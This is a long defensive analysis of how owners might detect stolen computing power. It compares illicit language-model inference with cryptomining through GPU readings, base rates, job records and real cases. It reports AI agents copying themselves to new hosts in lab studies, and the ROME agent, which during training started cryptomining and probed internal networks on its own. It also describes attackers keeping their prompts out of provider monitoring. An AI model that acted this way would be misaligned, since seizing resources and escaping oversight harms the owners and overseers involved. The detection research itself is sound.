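Failed installations can leave evidence too. The 27B model's weights reached the new host in 27 runs, but the server started in only 16 of them. In the other 11, an owner would probably have found tens of gigabytes of unexplained files but no GPU activity, so GPU monitoring alone would have missed these installations.

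Air and colleagues name large file transfers, unusual GPU utilization, new vLLM processes and network scanning as signs an owner could look for. They didn't test whether anyone would notice these signs. The target machines had no intrusion detection, and the results include the steps the agents completed but no GPU or power readings. Because the agents transferred and arranged the files differently from run to run, an alarm based on the volume of data would be more dependable than one tied to a particular copying program or folder.

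Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, simulated a company network of 33 machines at the University of Toronto, with five designated as GPU hosts. In the main runs, all the inference ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network, so these runs can't show how a local model would have affected the hosts' readings.

Guan and colleagues tested local models separately on the five GPU hosts. The agent copied itself, started a local model server and launched the new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Without the local model, it succeeded in 93.8%. They attribute most of the gap to the extra work of installing libraries, configuring the server and getting it to run. Each of these steps can also leave files, log entries or crashed processes for the owner to find.

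No machine in the simulated network had software to detect intrusions, and the published results cover the worm's spread rather than GPU telemetry. The recurring traces that Guan and colleagues describe are in network connections and logins. The Hacker News also recommends watching for language-model inference on unexpected machines, which is sensible, but the main runs couldn't test this advice.

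### Agents whose model runs elsewhere

An agent doesn't need a model on the machine it occupies. In the Toronto design, the 28 machines without GPUs forward their requests to one that has a GPU. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run, of which at most five could have had GPUs. Even if all five had run a local model, about three quarters of the occupied machines would have shown no inference load.

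PromptLock is a ransomware prototype that the security company ESET found in August 2025. According to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*, it doesn't download the multi-gigabyte model it relies on, but can contact a server that already runs it. The model writes short scripts, which the infected machine executes. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* reports that the program came from an academic study, so it isn't evidence of a real attack.

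When a host runs an agent but the model runs on an outside server, the host has no model weights, and its GPU utilization, VRAM use and power stay at their usual levels unless one of the agent's tools uses the GPU. Network traffic is also light, since a 10,000-token prompt is only about 40 KB of text, though this is more than the roughly one-kilobyte job messages a mining pool sends. The only remaining signs are the agent program, its irregular child processes and its connections to the outside server, so a miner on the same machine would be much easier to notice.

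### Agents that borrow a model server

The inference may run on a second victim's hardware. VPN Central's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed. The attacker used the model on a misconfigured Ollama server to direct an automated hacking tool.

The owner of an inference server has already installed the serving program and the weights, so a search for new files or unfamiliar processes would find nothing unless the intruder added weights for a different model. The driver calls would also look normal, because the approved program makes them.

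The timing and origin of requests can still reveal the intruder. The GPU may be busy when no authorized user is running the model, and the server's log may contain requests at odd hours. Murtuza found that LM Studio's logs also record the network addresses of other devices that send requests. If the agent runs on the same machine as the borrowed model, its child processes are another clue.

These clues help only if someone knows the server's normal pattern of use and checks the log. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, found 32% on the networks of the largest cloud providers and another 32% on telecom and residential networks. On a home computer, probably only the owner could tell which requests don't belong.

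## Ordinary GPU use and the false-alarm problem

A busy graphics card or a large model in memory is evidence of theft only on machines where it is rare, so an owner needs to know a machine's normal legitimate use before setting an alarm. The most detailed public records of legitimate GPU use come from a supercomputer.

### Two months of jobs on Perlmutter

The Perlmutter supercomputer, at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, has 1,792 machines with four A100 cards each. Two studies each analysed a month of its work, combining GPU readings taken every ten seconds with records of who ran which job.

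*Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 jobs run on Perlmutter in July 2024 and records each job's peak readings. GPU utilization peaked at 75% or more in 63% of jobs, and memory use peaked at 15% or less, or 6 GB on these 40 GB cards, in 37%. A Pearl miner's high utilization and roughly 3 GB of memory would each be ordinary on Perlmutter, though the study doesn't report how many jobs had both. A large language model's memory use wouldn't stand out either, since 16% of jobs filled at least three quarters of a card's memory.

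*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, covers 75,703 jobs from March 2025 and mostly uses averages. The median single-machine job averaged 38% GPU utilization, while the average peak in the earlier study was 72%. Much of that gap probably comes from comparing averages with peaks, so an owner who takes a "normal" value from a survey should check which one it is.

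The later study also found that 81% of jobs were memory-bound. For each reading, Cankur and colleagues estimated arithmetic intensity as

I = (a_c × P_peak) / (a_m × B)

where a_c is the fraction of time the arithmetic circuits were active, a_m is the same fraction for memory traffic, and P_peak and B are the card's maximum calculating speed and memory bandwidth. They labelled each job by the majority of its readings. On such a machine, learning that a job is memory-bound would rule out very little.

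The 81% is probably too high. The calculation includes only double-precision arithmetic, which scientific programs use heavily, so a job that does none gets an intensity of zero and is classified as memory-bound. Even a Pearl miner would be classified that way. Calculations for other types of arithmetic also gave about 80%, but each has the same weakness.

Tensor-core use is a better clue on Perlmutter, because only about 28% of jobs used tensor cores beyond a very low threshold. The largest group, 44%, used only the double-precision circuits. Sustained tensor-core work would therefore narrow the search on this machine, but not on a cluster that mostly trains or runs AI models.

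Timing is less helpful because both a miner's constant load and an agent's intermittent load are common in legitimate work. Cankur and colleagues scored each job's unsteadiness as 1 minus its average utilization divided by its peak. A miner at constant load would score close to 0, and an agent that keeps the GPU busy 40% of the time would score about 0.6. Of the jobs averaging above 70% utilization, 89% scored below 0.3. Of those averaging below 30%, two thirds scored above 0.7.

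### Where language models are ordinary

Neither Perlmutter study counts language models. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied a university AI cluster with 756 GPUs and confirmed 1,725 (14.6%) of the 11,791 jobs that ran for at least two hours as model serving.

The share was far lower on Harvard's Kempner cluster. In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) searched about 500,000 job records and found that 903, or about 0.2%, looked like vLLM serving. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they included short jobs and looked for one serving program, while Lei and colleagues kept only long jobs and searched the job descriptions for keywords. An owner who wants a base rate has to decide whether to count jobs, GPUs or hours, because that choice could change the rate by a factor of ten or more.

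Lei and colleagues also measured how often a program stayed loaded on a GPU while doing almost nothing, which they defined as compute and memory activity below 5%, with little data traffic, for at least five seconds. Serving jobs spent 61% of their time in this state. Among long jobs of all kinds, 15.4% spent more than half their time in it. A quiet GPU with full memory is therefore common on a research cluster, though it would be very strange on a gaming PC overnight. The typical quiet interval lasted nine seconds and one in ten lasted more than 44, so an agent's 20-second wait for a tool would not look unusual.

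GPUs use more power in these quiet periods than expected from theory. One L40S drew about 110 W while its program waited and about 35 W after the program ended. In a controlled test, power and clock speeds were still high after 34 minutes without work. The L40S job may not have involved a language model, but it suggests that a card with a model loaded and waiting could draw noticeably more power than an empty one.

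Commercial services run models almost exclusively. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform that serves AI agents on more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Automated triggers started 35.8% of the tasks, fairly evenly over the day, so an owner of such a platform couldn't treat agent traffic at 3 a.m. as suspicious.

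Many commercial models also get very few requests. In a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba, *C2CServe* (2026) found that the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined rarely used models on about 4,000 cards at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. About 3,000 of the cards had no valid inference traffic. The company kept the models loaded for later tests or in case it had to restore an older version, and the only GPU activity came from automatic health checks.

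GPU memory use varies widely even when every job is inference. *Harvest* (2026) cites a two-week study of one cloud provider's inference cluster, where average memory use was 43% and the median was 29%. An owner therefore couldn't conclude from low memory use alone that a GPU is mining, since a legitimate model server may also leave much of its memory unused.

There is little data on ordinary company servers. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a report that put average GPU utilization at 5% across 23,000 clusters running Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on groups of machines. The report comes from Cast AI, which sells cost-saving software and so has an interest in showing waste. If the figure is even roughly right, though, a company GPU that is busy all day is worth checking.

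The hardware survey by Steam, an online games store, is the closest thing to a census of personal computers. According to TechRadar (2026), 36% of participants in July 2026 had a card with at least 16 GB of VRAM, and 47% had 8 GB or less. HotHardware suspects that the sudden rise in 16 GB cards reflects a quirk of the survey. The survey doesn't record what people run on their cards, but a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model would fit on most of them, and a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model would fit only on the larger ones.

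Some people legitimately run language models on gaming cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) recommends the practice to small firms and tests it on three of Nvidia's RTX 50-series cards. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose an owner has 10,000 GPUs and thieves are using 10 of them. An alarm's performance depends on its recall, the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags. No study reports either rate for illicit inference or for mining on a mixed fleet. The calculation below uses a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06% from Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier had a different task, recognizing AI training. It also assumes that no legitimate user does the kind of work the alarm looks for.

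1. The alarm catches 10 × 0.989 = 9.9 of the illicit jobs, or about 10.
2. The other 9,990 GPUs produce 9,990 × 0.0306 = 305.7 false alarms, or about 306.
3. The share of alarms that are right is 9.9 / (9.9 + 305.7) = 3.1%.

So about 97% of alarms would be false, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one GPU. If each alarm took 20 minutes to investigate, the owner would spend about 105 hours finding 10 thefts.

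Real monitoring would be harder because the test repeats every half minute. At the same error rate, the 2,880 windows in a day would produce about 880,000 wrong labels on innocent GPUs. The owner could wait for three suspicious windows in a row before acting. If the errors were independent, the expected number of innocent GPUs flagged in all three would be 9,990 × 0.0306³, or about 0.3. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a legitimate program that resembles a miner in one window is likely to resemble one in the next.

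The owner can also make the alarm stricter. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier gives a probability, so its user can move the threshold, accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the borrowed figure, without the classifier missing many real cases.

### What an "inference" label is worth

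The calculation changes when some GPUs run language models legitimately. A convenient way to follow the change is to use odds. The odds of theft on a randomly chosen GPU are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 999. A label multiplies those odds by

L = P(label if theft) / P(label if no theft)

If the thief is running a language model, the numerator is 0.989. A GPU without a thief can get the "inference" label in two ways. It may be running a legitimate model that the classifier recognizes, or doing something else that the classifier mistakes for one. If a fraction b of honest GPUs run models, the denominator is

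0.989 × b + 0.0306 × (1 − b)

On a cluster where 90% of GPUs already run models, the denominator is 0.890 + 0.003 = 0.893 and the factor is 0.989 / 0.893, or about 1.1, so the odds hardly change. Where only 1% run models, the denominator is 0.0099 + 0.0303 = 0.0402 and the factor is about 25.

Where mining is never legitimate, a GPU in legitimate use can be labeled "mining" only by mistake. With the same borrowed rates, the factor is therefore 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32, regardless of how many models run on the cluster.

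| Label and setting | Chance that an honest GPU gets the label | Factor on the odds of theft | Chance of theft after the label, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inference", 90% of GPUs run models | 89.3% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| "Inference", 50% run models | 51.0% | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| "Inference", 14.6% run models | 17.1% | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| "Inference", 1% run models | 4.0% | 25 | 2.4% |
| "Mining", never legitimate | 3.1% | 32 | 3.1% |

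Every row assumes the classifier recognizes a language model equally well, so its accuracy doesn't explain the gap between 1.1 and 32. In the first row, even a classifier that never made a mistake would give a factor of only 1 / 0.9, or 1.1. A perfect "mining" label, by contrast, would be conclusive.

The factor of 32 may be too high for Pearl, because the false-positive rate for a "mining" label might exceed 3% on an AI cluster, where legitimate programs also multiply matrices.

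### Four hosts

On **a personal computer with a gaming card**, the base rate depends on how the owner uses it. If the owner has never installed a language model, an "inference" label is almost as strong a sign of unauthorized use as a "mining" label, but it tells them little if they use a local model every day. Mining can also be legitimate, since many people presumably mine Pearl on their own gaming cards. Games also produce long periods of high GPU use. The best clue may be the time of day, because high GPU use while nobody is at the computer needs an explanation.

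**A company server without a GPU** normally runs a database, a website or a payroll system. Mining and language-model inference would both be out of place there, and either would have to use the CPU. Rahman and Tajdari's rates don't apply because they come from GPU readings, but the same reasoning does, since a label is strong evidence when legitimately used machines almost never receive it. Google's warning to watch for new AI installations should be especially useful on such a server.

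**A shared research cluster** falls in between. The "inference" label has a factor of about 6 using the university cluster's 14.6%, and about 30 using the Kempner cluster's 0.2%. Both figures are rough because they treat shares of jobs as shares of GPUs. Many research jobs also fail. On the Kempner cluster, only 72% of jobs on a single H100 and 38% of those on four succeeded, so a crashed model server is routine there, though it might be a sign of an intruder on a payroll machine.

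Illicit inference is hardest to recognize by workload type on a commercial inference cluster, because the GPUs already run language models, agents call those models at all hours, and many GPUs hold a model that nobody is using. A miner should be easier to identify, as long as the classifier can tell mining from heavy prefill.

| Host | Legitimate language models | Factor for an "inference" label | Factor for a "mining" label | Records to check against |
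|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with a gaming card | Depends on the owner | About 32 if the owner runs none, close to 1 if the owner runs one constantly | About 32, unless the owner mines | Usually none |
| Company server without a GPU | Almost none | High, but no measured rates | High, but no measured rates | List of approved services, if the company keeps one |
| Shared research cluster | 0.2% to 14.6% of jobs in two surveys | About 6 to 30 | About 32 | Scheduler's job records |
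| Commercial inference cluster | Nearly all GPUs; 90% in the example | About 1.1 | About 32, perhaps less for Pearl | Customer accounts and request logs |

### Checking activity against job records

An owner can avoid many false alarms by checking whether anyone scheduled the work, whatever kind it is. On most research clusters, users submit jobs to a scheduler such as Slurm, which assigns machines and records who submitted each job, which machines it used, and when it started and ended.

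The GPU readings on Perlmutter don't include job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues matched them to job records by time and machine name. If a job was running on that machine at the time of the reading, they assigned the reading to that job. Lei and colleagues did much the same with one reading per second. An owner looking for intruders would run the same procedure and examine the readings that match no job. If those readings show heavy GPU use, the GPU is either running unrecorded maintenance or being used without permission.

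Both groups discarded these leftovers because they were studying jobs. Neither reports how many there were or how active the GPUs were at the time, so the false-alarm rate of this check is unknown. It could be very low. If unexplained activity appeared at any moment on every hijacked GPU but on only one in 1,000 of the others, the factor would be 1,000, and about half the alarms would be correct even in a fleet full of language models.

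Routine work such as Ant Group's health checks could raise the false-alarm rate. A simple comparison of GPU activity with customer requests would have flagged about 3,000 cards there, although all of them were doing what the company had set them to do. The owner would first have to list such routine activity and exclude it.

The check also needs records, which a home computer doesn't have and some universities don't keep. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a setup where each research student has a separate virtual machine, with no scheduler or central management. It predicts average GPU utilization below 30% on these machines, which leaves long idle periods when only the student could notice another program using the GPU.

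The check also misses jobs that a thief submits with a stolen password, because the scheduler records them under a legitimate user's name. Shared accounts cause the same problem, since the scheduler records jobs under a project or service and no particular person can say whether a job was theirs. With individual accounts, the hardware's owner can at least send users a list of their recent jobs and ask them to report any they don't recognize.

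Job records also contain little information about the work itself. Slurm's records on the Kempner cluster showed how heavily each job used its GPUs, but not whether it ran a model or which one. Balamurugan and Bush chose not to read users' job scripts, for privacy reasons. Cluster operators could instead ask users to state the type of work when they submit a job. The "inference" label would then regain most of its value, because the base rate of language models should be close to zero among jobs that users described as fluid simulations.

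The hardest case is spare capacity inside an approved job. Perlmutter gives every job whole machines, even if the user needs only one GPU, so 12% of four-GPU jobs, or about 7,700 in the month, never used three of their GPUs. Of the 2,947 jobs whose users asked for 80 GB GPUs, 55% never used more than half of the memory on any one GPU. If an intruder's program ran on one of the idle GPUs, matching by machine and time would attribute its activity to the approved job. The owner could compare the job with the same user's earlier runs, but a change might have an innocent cause, and often only the user would know that the program was meant to run on a single GPU.

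## Real cases of stolen computing power and how they were noticed

Investigators have noticed thefts of computing power mainly through network traffic, decoy servers and bills. None of the accounts below describes a GPU reading as the first sign of theft, even where the thieves used GPUs. Most of the cases involve cryptomining or unauthorized use of an existing model. Only one involves intruders who apparently installed their own models on a victim's machines, and it is the least documented.

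### An AI agent that mined on its developers' GPUs

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an open-source agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. ROME attempted these tasks in sandboxes, closed-off environments where it could use tools and run code.

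Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were traffic patterns typical of cryptomining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it.

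The AI agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. Its own model was running with permission, so this was unauthorized mining, not illicit inference. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't name the coin or say how many GPUs the agent used or how long the mining lasted, and it doesn't mention any change in GPU utilization, memory or power.

The team says the first signal didn't come from the training curves. But those curves typically show how well a model is learning, so this is little evidence of whether a GPU monitor would have caught the mining. Extra load could have been hard to see on this system. Demand for GPUs peaked when many attempts began together, then dropped while a few slow ones finished, which left many cards underused. A miner that filled those gaps would have raised utilization on machines where it already varied widely.

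The irregular timing is also unusual for a miner. Each task had its own sandbox, so the mining probably stopped when the sandbox closed. An owner looking for one process that runs at full load for days might have missed the mining.

### A mining botnet on AI servers

Researchers discovered the PoeLLM botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one operator's control, from outside the victims' networks. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, found it in June 2026 while investigating a flaw in another product, the mobile gateway Ivanti Sentry. According to Markovic, one hijacked gateway had contacted an unfamiliar server and soon afterwards begun scanning for other vulnerable machines. From there, Lumen used its traffic records to trace more than 3,400 hijacked servers.

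Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service. Mining traffic is useful for detection because a miner has to send its results somewhere to earn money, and the victims of one campaign often send them to the same place. Even when the amount of data is small, an investigator can search for a known destination, or start from one victim and look for other machines that contact the same address.

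Network monitoring can miss these infections. Akamai describes a Monero miner, found on Ollama servers, whose disguise gets it past the usual blocks on mining-pool traffic. Kapko also reports that crowd-sourced security tools never detected many of the PoeLLM operator's control servers, so an owner who only compared traffic with public lists of bad addresses could have missed the infection.

GPU readings don't appear in these accounts, and they might not have helped, because one of the two miners was XMRig, which usually mines Monero on the CPU. CPU load would have been a better signal, especially on servers running LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models, often on other machines, so it may need little computing power itself, and a miner using every core would then stand out.

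Microsoft (2026) also found that intruders had put a miner on a compromised LiteLLM server. It recommends monitoring the programs that such a gateway starts and the gateway's access to passwords and keys. Those signs don't depend on the machine's workload, so they could reveal an agent as well as a miner.

Nobody has established whether the PoeLLM operator also used the victims' language models. A Black Lotus Labs engineer told Kapko that the malware would allow it, but the operator's activities beyond mining and scanning were still under investigation in October. The contact with a mining service wouldn't have revealed any illicit inference on the same servers, so an owner who finds a miner on a model server should check the request log too.

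### Models inside breached clouds

The clearest report of illicit inference with an intruder's own model is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google observed suspected activity by UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions for several years. The group appears to have deployed open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside compromised cloud environments. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the models used the victims' computing power.

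SiliconANGLE doesn't name the model or hardware, or report how Google noticed the activity. The case is evidence that intruders have begun to run models on other people's machines, but it doesn't show how easy those models were to detect.

The apparent motive affects who can notice the theft. A company that sells access to a language model can monitor requests and close an abuser's account. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508 kept its prompts away from this kind of monitoring by running models inside the breached clouds. That leaves mainly the victim and the cloud provider to notice. A miner usually can't avoid outsiders so completely, because it has to submit its work to a pool or a cryptocurrency network.

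CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 went undetected in some networks for more than a year, and that Google believes the known victims are only a fraction of the total. The report describes the group's espionage in general, so it doesn't show how long any model ran unnoticed. But a group that can hide its espionage for a year may also be able to hide a model server.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says the working assumption is now that every threat actor uses AI in some way. Legitimate use is growing too. An organization that has just installed an AI system expects its computing use to jump, so a second, unauthorized model might look like part of the new system. The odds calculation for clusters full of language models supports this, since an "inference" label there gives almost no information about theft.

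The new system provides only limited cover. Whoever installed it should know which machines and models it uses, so a jump in load on a different machine, or an extra set of weights, still needs an explanation. It also provides less cover once the owner has a few weeks of normal readings to compare. Mining could be mistaken for the new system too, but its constant load would be a poor match for an office assistant that nobody uses at night.

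An intruder can also finish before anyone looks at a weekly or monthly report. In another intrusion from Google's report, an intruder set up a group of AI agents inside a victim's cloud and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the victim's own addresses. SiliconANGLE doesn't say where the agents' model ran, so this may not have been illicit inference.

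Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets in the second quarter of 2026. The best evidence for an agent that carries its own model from host to host is still the laboratory work on self-replication.

### A borrowed model on an exposed server

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case from Sysdig in which a hacking tool relied on someone else's Ollama server, which accepted requests from anyone on the internet. On 12 June 2026, somebody connected the tool to the server for about eight and a half hours. The tool connected again two days later for three sessions totaling about six and a half hours.

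The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open models, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and three were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer. Clark doesn't say which model answered or what hardware it ran on. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest open model would need about 2 GB for its weights and the largest about 35 GB, so the list of names is little help in estimating the server's VRAM use.

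Sysdig discovered the misuse because it could observe the model server. Every request contained the tool's instructions for that step, so the researchers could reconstruct the tool's design in detail. GPU readings could not have shown this. Clark writes that an owner would see only "elevated compute and an open port".

That rise in computing use might have been small. Clark says the tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack. If it made 500 calls in the first session and each kept the GPU busy for 10 seconds, the GPU would have worked for 5,000 of the session's 30,600 seconds, or about 16%. Its average over 24 hours would be under 6%, compared with close to 100% for a GPU miner.

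Clark goes too far in arguing that an exposed server is by definition one that its owner isn't watching, because some owners may open a server deliberately and still read its logs. But an owner who hasn't noticed that strangers can use a server probably isn't studying its power draw either. The same owner might also overlook a miner, so the case is as much evidence about neglected machines as about inference.

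All the targets in the requests were on private networks, including practice applications that the user had apparently built, so this isn't a confirmed attack on outside victims either. Clark concludes that the tool was still under development and its purpose was unclear, though using the server without permission was theft whatever the tool was for.

### Stolen accounts and the bill

Sysdig introduced the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run a victim's paid AI models. Security companies now also apply it to the misuse of exposed servers like the one above. When a thief uses stolen credentials, the model runs on the provider's hardware, so the victim receives a bill but has no GPU to inspect. The owner of an exposed server can inspect its GPU but doesn't receive a bill for the model's output.

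Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the security company Mandiant, puts the fraudulent cloud charges in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a company can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes. Sysdig's worst case in 2024 was $46,000 a day, or about $1,900 an hour. Even if "minutes" meant a full hour, the newer rate would be about 50 times higher.

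A bill of that size may well be the first sign the victim sees, but waiting for a monthly invoice would be expensive. Spending alerts that arrive within the hour would be more useful, as would alerts about requests from unfamiliar places.

Another intrusion in Google's September report falls between a stolen account and stolen hardware. In April, an attacker used an exposed access token to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense. SecurityBrief US describes what appears to be the same intrusion and adds that the attacker requested a higher GPU quota to keep the unauthorized AI work running. The victim's existing machines might have shown no sign of the intrusion. The account's administrative records would normally include the new machines and the quota request, and an alarm on those records could catch them before the charges built up.

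The bill is much less likely to reveal an intruder who takes over a machine that is already running. Cloud customers usually pay for a GPU machine by the hour, whether it is busy or idle, so a hidden model may add nothing to the cost. On a machine the victim owns, the extra cost is electricity. A 350 W card mining all day uses 8.4 kWh, which costs $1.26 at 15 cents per kWh, or about $38 a month. A household might notice the increase, but a company with a hundred servers probably wouldn't.

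An agent would usually cost less in electricity than a miner. If the card drew 300 W for the 40% of the time it was working and 110 W while waiting, it would average 186 W, or about $20 a month, including what the idle machine would have used anyway.

### An agent with instructions to mine

Symantec's researchers captured an agent whose operators wanted both to steal inference and to mine cryptocurrency. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators sent the decoy the agent's complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

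The instructions told the model to spend up to 100,000 steps finding new targets, stealing data and installing cryptocurrency miners, without asking a person for approval. A day later, a second request from a different address contained a script for installing XMRig. The decoy recorded both requests but executed neither, so Symantec saw no machine on which the agent had installed a miner.

In the earlier A100 example, each step took 13.6 seconds of GPU work and 20 seconds of waiting. At that pace, an agent that used its full limit of 100,000 steps would run for about 39 days, with the GPU busy for nearly 16 of them. If it ran that long on one hijacked server, the owner would have many chances to notice.

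The plan would probably leave different traces on different machines. The owner of the borrowed model server would see bursts of inference and many logged requests from strangers, while the owners of the newly hijacked machines would see mining programs. Mining would make the agent's intrusions easier to discover on those machines because it would add a constant load and regular contact with a pool. Similarly, mining-like traffic from ROME was among the alerts that led the team to look at everything else ROME was doing.

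Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period. Most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed configuration files. The number reflects strong interest in unprotected models but doesn't measure how many real servers anyone used.

### How the alarms compare

| Case | What ran without permission | Whose hardware | What raised the alarm | Role of GPU readings |
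|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Mining started by an AI agent | The developers' training servers | A cloud firewall | None named |
| PoeLLM | XMRig and a second miner | More than 3,400 servers, most of them running AI services | A network company's traffic records | None named |
| UNC6508 (suspected) | Open-weight models | Victims' cloud machines | Not given by SiliconANGLE | None named |
| Exposed Ollama server | The owner's own model, driving a hacking tool | A server open to the internet | Sysdig's view of the requests | None; owner would see "elevated compute" |
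| LLMjacking with stolen accounts | Paid models | The provider's | Probably the bill in many cases | Victim has no GPU to measure |
| Symantec's decoy | Nothing; the decoy only recorded requests | Symantec's | The requests themselves | None possible |

Network traffic led to the discovery of both confirmed mining cases, but mining accounted for only part of the suspicious traffic. ROME's firewall also flagged attempts to reach internal resources, and the search that uncovered PoeLLM began with signs of contact with a control server and scanning for new victims. An agent that carried its own model as it spread would probably also scan for victims, so the same alerts could detect it.

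Mining alarms have a specific advantage because they can look for connections to a mining pool, a service that many miners share. A language model running on a hijacked machine doesn't have to contact a shared service, so traffic from two victims may have no destination in common. However, an agent that sends its requests to a hijacked server does leave repeated connections that an investigator could trace.

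None of these cases began with a complaint about a slow machine, even though a miner halved the frame rate of a video task in a bench test. Slowdowns may be more useful for detecting theft on personal computers, where someone is watching the screen, than on servers that answer a few requests an hour.

Telemetry was still useful after the first alarm. In the ROME case, the firewall alerted the team to a problem, and the system and training records showed when it happened and what had caused it. In a case of illicit inference, an owner who found an unexplained model file could similarly check stored GPU readings to see when the VRAM filled and how often the GPU worked.

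### The thefts that nobody reported

These cases can't show directly whether a miner or an agent is easier to detect, because a theft enters the public record only if somebody discovers it and publishes it. If R is the number of published reports of a kind of theft, then on average

R = N × d × p

where N is the number of thefts, d the chance that somebody discovers one, and p the chance that a discovery becomes public. For mining (m) and illicit inference (i), the ratio of reports is

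R_m / R_i = (N_m / N_i) × (d_m / d_i) × (p_m / p_i)

The number of public reports can't show by itself whether mining is more common than illicit inference or easier to discover. Suppose there were 100 reports of mining for every report of illicit inference. Mining would be 100 times as common if both kinds of theft were equally likely to be discovered and then made public. The same ratio would appear if both were equally common and equally likely to be made public once discovered, but mining was 100 times as likely to be discovered.

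Mining is probably far more common, since it is older and simpler to set up. Defenders have also had more practice against it and know the mining protocols and many of the pools. This experience may explain part of mining's higher discovery rate, and the gap could shrink as security teams learn to look for unauthorized models.

Unusual cases are more likely to be published. A single miner on a forgotten server isn't newsworthy, but PoeLLM was, because it had thousands of victims and a strange way of finding its control servers. Almost any use of AI by intruders is new enough to attract attention, so reports may overstate how common illicit inference is compared with mining. Several of the organizations that publish these cases also sell security products, which gives them a reason to choose striking examples.

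Decoys also introduce a bias. A decoy that poses as an open model server attracts people who want to borrow a model, so it will catch more of these people than intruders who bring their own weights. This is partly why two of the best-documented cases, Sysdig's and Symantec's, involve borrowed models. They provide a lot of information about the requests but almost none about the power, memory or timing of a hidden model.

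The time before discovery would be a better measure than the number of reports. The PoeLLM operator set up the first known control address on 13 April, and Black Lotus Labs encountered the operation about seven weeks later, in early June. Most of the victims may still not have known then. *Let It Flow* doesn't say how long ROME mined before the firewall's first alert, and SiliconANGLE gives no dates for UNC6508's models.

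A company could run a fairer test by placing a harmless miner and an unapproved language model on similar servers of its own and telling only a few people. It could then record how long security staff took to notice each one and which alarm they saw first.
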